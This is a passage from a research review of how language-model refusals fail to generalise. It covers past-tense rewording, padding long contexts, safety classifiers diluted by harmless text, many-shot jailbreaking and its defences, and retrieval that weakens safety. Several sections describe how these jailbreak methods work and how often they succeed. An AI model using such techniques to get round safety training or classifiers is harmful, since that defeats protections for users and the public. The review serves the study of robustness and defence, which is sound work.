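*SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) widened the comparison to 1,442 harmful requests, 13 models and several ways of prompting. Most models were worse at recognising harmful answers than at avoiding writing them, consistent with the multiple-choice results described earlier. System prompts that gave the model a role helped against attacks. Placing three examples from a general instruction dataset before a request could lead models to give harmful responses, even though the examples had not been chosen for being harmful.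 Asking for an explanation first generally made safety judgements worse, but this was tested on models from 2024 that were told to reason and may not hold for models trained to reason.

### A change of tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested an even smaller change of wording. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, up to 20 times each, and counted a request as answered if any version drew a harmful reply. By GPT-4's judgement, GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests and 88% of the rewritten ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0% to 53%, and Llama 3 8B, which had a safety prompt, from 0% to 27%. Allowing 20 attempts exaggerates the gap, but GPT-4o still answered 57% of the requests after a single attempt. A stricter judge lowered the 88% to 65%. Requests in the future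 tense succeeded less often, at 61% for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They kept the refusals fixed and varied the number of ordinary conversations in the training data. They measured over-refusal on 100 borderline requests.

| Refusals in the training mix | Past-tense requests answered | Over-refusal |
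|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred training examples in the missing wording closed the gap, including for requests that the training had not covered. But of the training mixes that closed it completely, even the one that led to the fewest refusals of borderline harmless requests made the model decline about a fifth of them. Adding more ordinary conversations reduced that share, though some of the gap remained at 2% refusals.

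### Surface pattern or imprecise boundary

These failures could mean that a model has learned a surface pattern and refuses when the words resemble its training examples, whatever the request means. Or the model may recognise harm reasonably well but separate requests it should refuse from those it should answer too imprecisely, and so get some wrong. Both explanations predict that new wording can cause failures and that training on examples in that wording will help, so the success of the past-tense training does not show which is correct.

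Some evidence does point to surface patterns. The past-tense questions worked less well for harassment, disinformation and sexual content, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute to telltale words that remain after the rewriting. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, found that separate safety classifiers rely on keywords and perform much worse when the keywords shift. Reducing that reliance was not enough to make them robust.

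Other evidence fits an imprecise boundary better. Changing the tense of a request also changes its meaning, since a historian might ask how people once did something. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which answered 78% of the past-tense requests. In successful cases, the summary of its reasoning often acknowledged that the request might be harmful, but the model wrongly treated the historical framing as a reason to answer. Earlier studies had also found that refusal training in English carries over to other languages, which could not be explained by the matching of English words. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suppose that models represent a concept similarly across languages but differently across tenses, though they did not test this.

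*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on three models to separate 100 harmful requests from 100 harmless ones. The probes did this well, but they misclassified as harmful the kind of harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. The paper concludes that these requests overlap with harmful ones in the model's internal representation. But a probe that had picked up on alarming vocabulary would make the same mistake, so the result is compatible with either explanation.

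A better test varies the structure of an input while keeping its meaning fixed. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) does this, for example by making the same request in one turn or over several, and finds different safety outcomes. An unclear line between harmful and harmless meanings cannot by itself explain these differences, because the meaning is the same. A guardrail that rewrites inputs into a structure that is easier to assess significantly improved refusal of harmful requests without over-refusing harmless ones.

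The results with and without chat markers suggest how the two explanations might fit together. Removing the markers did not change the wording of the requests, yet harmful answers increased on DirectHarm4, though not on AdvBench. Changing the format plausibly shifts the model's threshold for refusing, which affects requests close to that threshold but not blatant ones. If so, a test made up only of blatant requests can miss a format gap.

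## What long contexts do to refusal

The same harmful request can appear alone or surrounded by a lot of harmless text. Whether a model still refuses it in the longer context depends on length generalization, the ability to handle inputs longer than those seen in training. Most public safety examples are at most a few hundred tokens long, so they don't test this ability.

Length could affect refusal because the model may have to relate tokens that are further apart than its training usually required, or because the harmful text may lose influence among so much other text. In *TRA*, Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trace the poor length generalization of language models to both problems. Their models handled long inputs much better when attention dropped irrelevant tokens completely and measured distance only over the relevant ones.

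### Distances rarely seen in training

Many models, including the Llama and Qwen families, represent position through the distance between two tokens. A training text $s$ with $|s|$ tokens contains $|s|-i$ pairs at distance $i$, so a whole training corpus $\mathcal{C}$ contains

$$f(i) = \sum_{s \in \mathcal{C}} \max(|s| - i,\, 0)$$

such pairs. Every text supplies short distances. Only long texts supply long ones, and they supply few of them. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, counted the pairs in a public pretraining corpus cut into pieces of at most 2,048 tokens. Distances up to 1,024 made up more than 80% of the total, and distances of 1,536 or more made up less than 5%.

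Researchers trained two small models, one on text pieces of up to 2,048 tokens and the other on pieces of up to 4,096, and measured the longest text in which each could still find hidden numbers. Despite their different training lengths, both reached a usable length of 1,280 tokens after training on about the same number of token pairs that far apart. At the time, most open models could use less than half of the length they had trained on. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) still lists the shortage of long-distance training examples as a root cause of this gap.

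By the same formula, a 150-token safety example contains no pairs of tokens 150 or more positions apart. If 40,000 tokens of tool results separate a harmful request from the model's reply, such examples have given the model no training at that distance. Other training may have taught it to use text that far back, so the question is whether that ability carries over to refusal.

Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Extrapolation by Association* that this kind of borrowing is possible. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 16 digits, and the models failed on longer numbers. When the models also practised two parts of addition on numbers of up to 32 digits, they often learned to add at that length too. Practice at copying long numbers did not help, so the longer task had to be related to the shorter one. Results also varied between training runs that differed only in the model's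 random starting values.

Refusal might extend to long contexts in this way if it draws on skills that a model has practised there, such as finding an instruction in a document. But the transfer in these experiments was strongest when the two training lengths were within a factor of two of each other, whereas a 60,000-token context is 400 times as long as a 150-token safety example. Arithmetic in tiny models also differs greatly from refusal in a large one, so the experiments show a possible mechanism but give little evidence of how well it would work for refusal.

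### How harmless text dilutes attention

Dilution can happen even at familiar distances. In each attention head, the model gives every earlier token $j$ a score $e_j$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$a_j = \frac{\exp(e_j)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}.$$

Suppose a context has $n$ harmful tokens and $N$ harmless ones. Every harmless token scores $e$, and every harmful token scores $d$ higher. The harmful tokens then receive the share

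$$A = \frac{n\exp(e+d)}{n\exp(e+d) + N\exp(e)} = \frac{n\exp(d)}{n\exp(d)+N}.$$

With 100 harmful tokens and a score gap of $d = 3$, each harmful token gets about 20 times the weight of a harmless one. The harmful text then receives about 0.93 of the attention when there are 150 harmless tokens, but only about 0.06 when there are 32,000, although no score has changed. Keeping the share at 0.93 would require a gap of about 8.4.

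This is a toy model of a single head, and real scores vary from token to token. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, measured the difference between the highest and lowest score in each head of two Gemma models as they read about 4,000 tokens of code. The difference averaged 5.7 in one model and 5.8 in the other. Since $d$ cannot exceed this difference, an average head could give the 100 harmful tokens at most about half of its attention among 32,000 harmless ones. But the difference reached 14.8 in one head of the smaller model and 32.7 in one head of the larger, and if $d$ were that large, dilution would be negligible at this length.

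The same paper proves that dilution must eventually happen. If the scores in a head always stay within a range of width $\delta$, each of $m$ tokens receives a weight of at most $\exp(\delta)/m$, which shrinks towards zero as $m$ grows. The proof covers every head that attends to the whole context in a standard model. It doesn't establish the length at which a particular head fails, and a sharp head may work well at any length used in practice. Engineers can also replace softmax. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) uses a version that adjusts to context length, and models trained with it predicted text much better beyond their training length.

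### Safety classifiers on padded text

The clearest measurements of dilution come from safety classifiers, separate models that developers place around a chat model to label text as safe or unsafe. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 of them, counting two models twice because each has a strict and a loose setting. The researchers took labelled examples from 17 safety datasets and placed each one among harmless Wikipedia passages, in total lengths from about 250 to 32,000 words. As a control, they repeated an unsafe example until it filled the same length. The toy model predicts no loss in the control, because all the text is harmful.

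| Unsafe text correctly flagged | 250 words | 32,000 words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded with harmless text | 76% | 25% | −51 points |
| Harmful text repeated | 85% | 68% | −18 points |

Most of the loss therefore came from dilution. Some loss remained even when harmful text filled the whole input, possibly because the input was long or because it was odd and repetitive. As the input grew, the classifiers increasingly labeled everything safe. They did not become erratic, since their accuracy on safe text fell by only about one point on average.

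The models varied widely around the averages. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B fell from 84% to 69% on padded text, while WildGuard-7B fell from 86% to almost zero. At the greatest length, about 40% of WildGuard's outputs did not follow the required format. Chen and colleagues counted these as errors, so part of WildGuard's drop came from outputs that gave no usable verdict.

They then examined six of the classifiers at the token where the model produces its verdict. As the input grew from 250 to 32,000 words, the attention from this token to the harmful text fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, averaged over all heads and layers. The fall was roughly sixteenfold in the toy model, but a smaller one is expected if some heads are much sharper than others. The margin of the model's pre-softmax score for "unsafe" over its score for "safe" also shrank in all six models, and in several it often dropped below zero,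 which changes the verdict to "safe". Repeating the harmful text caused no such general shift.

Two interventions tested whether attention causes the errors. When the researchers hid everything except the harmful text, the six classifiers flagged 70.2% of unsafe cases, up from 47.8%. When they kept the same amount of random padding instead, the rate fell to 24.0%, so shortening the input was not enough. They also increased attention to the harmful text in the 5% of heads that most consistently picked it out. An eightfold increase raised the rate by 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads did not help. Attention in these heads affects the verdict but accounts for only part of the loss.

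The simplest remedy is to split the text into segments of 64 to 512 words, check each one separately and flag the whole text if any segment is unsafe. With the segment size chosen for each input length, splitting raised the six classifiers' average score across five test sets by about 22 points. On the main test, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms fell from 85.0 on the shortest inputs to 79.4 on the longest with splitting, and from 82.7 to 40.2 without it. Splitting helped little with classifiers that already performed well.

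Checking segments separately also gives a classifier more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless segments, independently of one another, it would flag about 47% of harmless 64-segment texts. Judging by the measured scores, real classifiers appear to raise fewer false alarms than this, but the risk grows with length. Splitting a text can also hide a harmful aim that becomes clear only across several segments.

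*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at Google DeepMind, with probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the internal activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on short attacks and on attacks embedded in large amounts of code. Harmless test prompts built in much the same way averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The first three rows of the table are probes, and the others are Gemini models prompted to classify the text.

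| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Highest average over any short window | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% |

The short and long attacks were different requests, so the smaller differences mean little. But the success of the short-window probe shows that signs of harm were still present in the activations and that averaging had obscured them. Taking a maximum, like splitting, can cause false alarms. One such probe flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts, though the version in the table flagged only 1.2%. The two larger Gemini models lost no accuracy on long inputs, so dilution does not reduce every detector's accuracy at lengths in current use.

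This evidence applies to a chat model's own refusals only by analogy. A classifier has to detect harmful content anywhere in a text, while a chat model has to work out what the user wants and whether to do it. A request at the end of a long prompt may stand out to the chat model because it is about to act on it. The classifiers in *LongGuard* are also fairly small. Their failures make dilution a plausible cause of missed refusals, but don't measure how often a chat model stops refusing.

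### Chat models and harmful requests in long text

Direct tests of chat models have found both large and small effects. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built *LongSafety*, a benchmark that shares its name with the training set described earlier and pairs 1,543 risky instructions with web documents averaging 5,424 words. GPT-4o gave safe answers to 73.7% of the instructions when they appeared alone and 40.4% when they appeared with the documents. Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 74.2% to 13.4%.

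The scoring exaggerates these gaps. In the long version, a case counted as safe only if the model answered safely both when the instruction came before the document and when it came after. The short version required only one safe answer. If GPT-4o's two answers were independent and each as likely to be safe as its answer in the short version, the stricter rule alone would have lowered its score to about 54%. Its actual score was even lower, so a gap probably remains, but it is smaller than 33 points.

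Adding documents changes a prompt's content as well as its length. In a follow-up with four models, relevant documents made answers less safe than random words or irrelevant documents of the same length did. Another test used contexts of different lengths, made up of the most relevant paragraphs. The Llama 3.1 models kept getting less safe as the text grew. GPT-4o's safety dropped sharply with the first 500 words and then hardly changed, which suggests that the topic of the added text mattered more than its length.

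Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested 15 newer models by inserting each of 100 explicit harmful requests into unrelated book passages used as padding, then asking the model to describe the complete procedure based on the inserted facts. The percentages are the share of responses that did not fulfil the harmful request.

| Model | No padding | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
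|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 55% |

Gemini 3 Flash accounts for more than half of the average fall at 64,000 tokens. Its decline is too large to be due to chance, and the requests were the same at every length. Length made little or no difference for most of the other models on this test. They did much worse when they had to assemble the harmful aim from fragments, which is a separate problem from length.

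The test could understate the gap for two reasons. First, the 100 requests come from AdvBench, whose blatant requests also failed to reveal the effect of removing Llama 2's chat markers. Second, a response counted as safe unless the judge model gave it the worst of five scores, so a model that never found the request would have passed. In a matching test with harmless requests, GPT-oss-20b's accuracy fell from 95% without padding to 75% at 64,000 tokens. Its 99% score on the harmful requests at that length may therefore include cases where it failed to find the request.

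### Agents with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to agents using AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that require several tool calls, with simulated tools and harmless versions for comparison. To keep the tasks easy, they gave the agents step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first. They then added random tokens, fiction, related articles, or descriptions of other tasks as padding before or after the task. The main results use random tokens placed after the task.

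| Model | Refusal of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% (final figure disputed, see below) | Fell to zero at 200,000 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Mostly 10–20%, with a jump near its context limit | Fell by about 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested beyond |

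The paper gives two figures for Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate at 200,000 tokens. The abstract says it fell to about 10%, but the results section describes it as half the initial rate, which would be about 40%. Both figures imply a large drop, but this doesn't mean that Grok carried out more harmful tasks at that length, because its performance on them also collapsed, mostly between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens.

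GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast also lost performance faster when the padding came after the task than when it came before. In real agent runs, tool results also accumulate after the user's request, though they are rarely random tokens. GPT-4.1-nano did better with fiction or related articles than with random tokens, so the main results may overstate the damage from ordinary text. Safety filters at the two providers used to access the models could also have caused some of the refusals.

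### When more refusal is confusion

As the context grew, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose and its performance on harmless tasks halved. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered many of the new refusals. An agent that has lost track of its task after 200,000 random tokens may reply that it cannot help, which a judge model can mistake for a refusal.

Newer models also decline more often in long contexts when nothing harmful is involved. For *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) wrote a program to generate an encyclopedia of 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures, so that models could not know the answers from training. Some questions contained a false statement. One gave a star's width as 500,000 kilometres, instead of the 412,000 in the text, and asked if that was right. The model should have corrected the figure. The table shows how often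 models declined these questions.

| Model | 2,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 70% | 90% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% | 32% | 22% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 4% | 25% |

These replies cite insufficient information, not harm. At 64,000 tokens, Haiku declined 70% of the questions with a false statement, even though every model answered at least 98% of plain questions about the text correctly, so the replies do not simply reflect a failure to find facts. Each figure rests on only 20 different questions, asked several times, but the rise also appeared when Eliav used the same questions at every length.

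A study of refusal in long contexts therefore needs harmless tasks that match the harmful ones. Let $R_h(f)$ be the refusal rate on harmful tasks in format $f$ and $R_b(f)$ the rate on their harmless counterparts. The difference

$$S(f) = R_h(f) - R_b(f)$$

measures how well the model's refusals separate the two. Suppose padding raises refusal from 5% to 40% on harmful tasks and from 0% to 35% on harmless ones. The refusal rate on harmful tasks has gone up by 35 points, but $S$ is 5 points in both formats, so the model has become no better at telling the tasks apart.

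*CyberDualEval* (2026) comes close to this measurement with a recent model, GPT-5.6 Terra, working as a coding agent. The agent analyses software, demonstrates a flaw and writes an exploit in three separate phases. On 50 tasks, the researchers compared agents that started each phase with an empty context and agents that kept everything from earlier phases. Keeping the context added an average of about 330,000 input tokens to the second phase, counting the same text again at each step. The rate of correct refusals fell by 3.9 points, and the rate of correct compliance did not change. Fifty tasks are far too few to distinguish such a small drop from chance. But the result makes a collapse like Grok 4 Fast's unlikely for this model in this setting, where the extra context was the agent's own earlier work instead of random tokens.

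## Many examples in the context

The padding in those tests was mostly unrelated to the request, but a model can treat the earlier turns in an agent's context as examples of how to respond. In-context learning is the ability to infer from examples in the context how to continue, without changing the model's weights (the parameters set by training). For example, a model given a list of English words with their French translations will translate the next English word.

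Models also learn unintended patterns from examples in their context. One test in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) used only long examples for one category and only short examples for the other. Models generally began to associate length with category after about eight examples, and the effect typically grew with more.

A long context gives a model evidence about how to behave, which can conflict with its safety fine-tuning. Anil and colleagues showed in 2024 that enough examples of unwanted behaviour in the context can override the refusals of models from several companies.

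### The power law

Anil and colleagues measured the negative log-probability of the demonstrated behaviour, $-\log p$, which falls as the behaviour becomes more likely. With $n$ examples in the context, it roughly follows a power law:

$$L(n) = C\,n^{-a}.$$

Taking logarithms gives a straight line, $\log L = \log C - a \log n$. The constant $C$ sets the line's height and $a$ its steepness. To bring $L$ down to a chosen level $L^*$ takes

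$$n^* = \left(\frac{C}{L^*}\right)^{1/a}$$

examples. The table uses invented values and $L^* = 1$, which corresponds to a probability of about 37%.

| $C$ | $a$ | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 64 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 256 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 4,096 |

With $a = 0.5$, doubling $C$ means that it takes four times as many examples to reach the same point. Halving $a$ multiplies the number by 64, and if $a$ were zero, no number of examples would be enough. Anil and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised $C$ and left $a$ unchanged. Such training increases the number of examples needed to cause the failure, but a longer context can still hold enough of them.

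The law's limits are easiest to see on ordinary tasks. *MatheMagic* (2025) tests whether models can infer an altered rule of arithmetic from examples. GPT-5 improved steadily and levelled off at around 32 examples, while the accuracy of the much smaller Llama 3 8B dropped sharply after 128. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), performance rose, peaked and then declined, with a sharp drop beyond 900 examples even in larger models. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) likewise notes that more examples do not consistently help, especially in smaller models. A fitted curve therefore predicts performance poorly far beyond the range that researchers measured.

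### The Bayesian account

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offer an explanation for the curve. They suppose that a model has learned several kinds of behaviour and gives each a prior probability, its starting belief about which one the context calls for. Each example then updates that belief by Bayes' theorem. With only two candidates, an unwanted behaviour $u$ and a safe one $s$, the odds in favour of $u$ after $n$ examples of it are

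$$\frac{\rho_u}{\rho_s}\left(\frac{p_u}{p_s}\right)^{Kn}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the prior, $p$ is the probability of such an example under each behaviour, and $K$ measures how efficiently the model learns from an example. Suppose the prior odds are one to a million and each example doubles the odds. The odds are about even after 20 examples. If safety training cut the prior odds by another factor of a million, 40 examples would bring them to about even. Training that changes only the prior therefore gives little protection in this idealised model.

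Arora and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial text from five known sources, then examined what further training changed. When they fine-tuned a model on one source, its prior shifted abruptly towards that source after a certain amount of training, and larger models needed more training before this happened. Smaller amounts of fine-tuning left the model's knowledge of the other sources largely intact. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, altered more of that knowledge but also lowered the probabilities for the preferred source.

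The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B had a lower prior on unsafe behaviour than the base version, but its posterior on that behaviour still saturated once the context held enough examples. This supports the view that post-training made the behaviour less likely at the outset without making it harder to learn from the context.

The evidence for the formula itself is weaker. On the artificial data, Arora and colleagues fitted each law to the first 5% of the curve and predicted the rest. The Bayesian law had the lowest error, at 0.049 compared with 0.062 for the power law. On seven chat models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, most differences between the laws were not statistically significant. The researchers left out the last tenth of each context because many models deteriorated there. They do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

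Real models seem to gain less from each additional example than the ideal Bayesian learner would. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, add a discount for this, which brings the power law and the Bayesian account together:

$$\log \text{odds} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

The term $b$ is the log of the prior odds, $N$ is the number of examples and $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence. For a behaviour that training has suppressed, $b$ is negative, and the odds become even at

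$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

This $\alpha$ is not the exponent $a$ above, but the arithmetic is similar. If $\alpha = 0.5$, making $b$ twice as negative quadruples the number of examples needed.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 128 yes-or-no questions answered in character, for instance as a narcissist. As examples were added, the probability of an answer in character followed an S-shaped curve, changing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations shifted the curve left or right, as a change in the prior would. The predicted crossover points correlated with the measured ones at $r = 0.97$. Answers about personality are easier to measure than compliance with harmful requests. But if refusal follows a similar curve, a model could look unaffected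 in a test with few examples and then change quickly with a few more.

### Training on contexts with many examples

If $a$ is what matters in the long run, the obvious remedy is to train models to respond correctly after a context full of unwanted examples. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) did this with the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. Some of their roughly 4,000 training items contained at least eight examples of the model insulting the user or answering harmful questions. Each of these items ended with a polite answer or a refusal, and the loss covered only that final response. The other items were ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve normal chat and in-context learning.

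Each cell in the table gives the percentage of 100 responses that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate. The harmful questions come from a dataset not used in training.

| Test and model | No examples | 4 examples | 48 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults, original | 98 | 58 | 4 |
| Insults, fine-tuned | 98 | 98 | 100 |
| Harmful questions, original | 99 | 94 | 71 |
| Harmful questions, fine-tuned | 100 | 100 | 99 |

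A test without examples would have shown almost no difference between the two models.

The researchers also tested contexts where the surrounding software strips role markers from the user's text, so the examples no longer carry the markup of real assistant turns. Stripping the markers alone brought the original model to at least 99% on three sets of harmful questions, but only to 27% on insults. Under the same condition, fine-tuning left the intercept of the fitted line for insults at 0.37 but changed its slope from −0.013 to 0.005, so the unwanted behaviour no longer became more likely with more examples.

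This contradicts the finding that fine-tuning moves only $C$. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to the variety of their training data, where half of the unwanted examples had unfamiliar role markers. Without these, the effect did not extend beyond the training set. They also suspect that their small model resisted the stripped examples partly because it could not parse the unfamiliar markers, so a larger model might benefit less from stripping.

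Fine-tuning did not completely flatten the slope on one set of harmful questions, where it was still −0.011 and the researchers project that the model would begin to fail at about 256 examples, or roughly 32,000 tokens. They tested only up to 8,192 tokens, far below the length of many agent contexts.

Fine-tuning did little harm to ordinary abilities. The fine-tuned model learned a new task from up to 64 examples as well as the original did. However, the task involved sequences of ones and zeros, and the training mix contained number sequences, so this is a fairly easy test of whether in-context learning survived. Over-refusal fell, and scores for general conversation did not change significantly. But in long, harmless conversations from a public chat site, Claude preferred the original model's response 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22%. The fine-tuned model's answers were still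 appropriate, but they had less explanation and fewer lists.

Other training methods have increased over-refusal more. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tested MUSE, which trains on multi-turn conversations. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the rate of harmful responses after many unwanted examples from 63.5% to 25.0%, but over-refusal on XSTest rose from 9% to 28%. Ackerman and Panickssery measured over-refusal with a different test, so the two results do not show which training data is better.

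Training on long contexts is expensive, and it would help if shorter ones were enough. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, prove an encouraging result for a simplified attention model that learns linear relationships from examples, some of which an adversary has altered. Their bound on the error grows with

$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}},$$

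where the two $M$s count the altered examples in testing and training. Doubling the number in training compensates for four times as many in testing. Experiments on five language models showed a similar relationship, though with a different kind of attack that does not rely on examples of bad behaviour.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for agents that learn from their own history how to move safely through a simulated room. After ten episodes, an agent trained on histories of 300 steps was safer than one trained on histories of 1,500 steps. By the fiftieth episode, the agent trained on shorter histories had a safety cost of 4.66, compared with 0.62 for the other. These agents are not language models, but the result shows that safe behaviour can look better on short histories and still fail on longer ones.

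### Good examples

Under the Bayesian formula, examples of good behaviour should also count as evidence. Bigelow and colleagues found similar curves for harmless traits, such as an interest in science, and for a task with switched labels, so the shape isn't specific to harm. Traits that the model already favoured rose faster or levelled off earlier, which suggests that safe examples would have little effect on a model that already refuses nearly everything it should.

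In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added three examples, either refusals or harmless questions with answers, to two safety prompts and tested small open models on disguised harmful requests. One prompt described the model as a safe assistant, and the other made safe answers its task. The abstract reports gains of up to 4.5 points with the first prompt. Averaged over all four benchmarks, however, the share of safe responses fell by 0.6 to 4.0 points, depending on the prompt and the kind of example, with wide variation between models. On AdvBench, Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode became less safe with every combination of prompt and example type, by 5 to 16 points. These results show that a few safe examples are not a reliable safeguard, but three are too few to trace a curve and so can't settle whether safe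 examples follow the same law.

The position of examples in the context may matter more than their number. Chen and colleagues added one fixed example of a refusal to contexts full of examples of unwanted behavior and measured how often Llama 3.1 8B then responded harmfully to HarmBench requests.

| Position of the refusal example | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| None added | 63.5% |
| Start of the context | 58.0% |
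| Middle | 42.5% |
| End, after the request | 4.2% |

The paper gives the 63.5% figure for 32 unwanted examples in one place and for 64 in another, so the exact number of examples is uncertain. Over-refusal on XSTest barely changed, from 9.0% to 9.2%. Newer and larger models also depended less on the added refusal. With 256 unwanted examples and no added refusal, Gemini 2.5 Flash responded harmfully in 10.7% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 12.1%. The added refusal reduced these rates to at most 2.1% and 2.5%, respectively.

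The simple Bayesian formula cannot explain the effect of position, because it multiplies the evidence from each example, so their order makes no difference. Chen and colleagues instead describe in-context learning as a temporary form of fine-tuning, in which the last example acts as a strong correction. In two small models, the internal representation of a fixed harmful request did move step by step from the region of harmful requests to that of harmless ones as the number of unwanted examples increased from 1 to 16. But their derivation defines the effect of the context as a step of fine-tuning on its examples, so it assumes the equivalence it is supposed to prove. A simpler possibility is that the last example works by putting a refusal immediately before the model starts to write.

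### Number or length

Adding examples also makes the context longer, so some of the effect could come from length and dilution. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied the examples and the context length separately in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* and concluded that length mattered more than the number or content of the examples.

Length cannot explain the whole effect. Four examples of insults take up little space, yet they reduced appropriate responses in Ackerman and Panickssery's original model from 98% to 58%. Four examples of answers to harmful questions had much less effect in the same model, so the content of the examples also matters. A pattern that the model readily imitates can change its behaviour within a few exchanges, while stronger refusals may give way only when the context is long enough for its length to contribute.

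If the pattern is responsible, the training data needs contexts in which the model breaks with earlier bad behaviour, but if length is responsible, it needs long contexts of any kind, including harmless ones. Kim and colleagues' comparison of the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B suggests that addressing one cause does not address the other, since the chat version resisted harmful examples better than the base model but was more vulnerable after harmless ones.

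## Harmful material in documents and search results

In a short chat, the harmful text and the harmful request are usually the same few sentences. The training data therefore fits a rule of refusing when the user wants something harmful equally as well as a rule of refusing when harmful content appears anywhere in the context. The two rules can give different results when the context includes documents. A content moderator may ask for a summary of a threatening letter, which is an innocent request about harmful text. A fraudster may ask for help with a scam and supply only an ordinary staff directory.

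Huang and colleagues, who built the long-context training set described earlier, divide such contexts into three kinds by where the harm lies. The examples here are invented.

| Kind of context | Documents | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Query harmful | A company's staff directory | Write an email that poses as the payroll office and asks for passwords |
| Partly harmful | A year of customer letters, one of them threatening | List the most common complaints |
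| Fully harmful | A collection of scam emails | Translate them into French |

Refusing is right in the first case and a mistake in the second. The third is debatable because either a fraud investigator or a fraudster could ask for that translation.

### Retrieval from a harmless collection

In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, software searches a collection for passages related to the user's question and places them in the context. Developers use it to keep answers current and to reduce invented facts. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, found that it can also make answers less safe, even when the collection is trustworthy. They put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without the five best-matching paragraphs from Wikipedia, and used a safety classifier to label the answers. With retrieval, they instructed the models to use only those paragraphs. Eight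 of the 11 models were markedly less safe with retrieval than without it.

The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for five of the models. A set of paragraphs counts as unsafe if two judge models agreed that at least one of its paragraphs was unsafe.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
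| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
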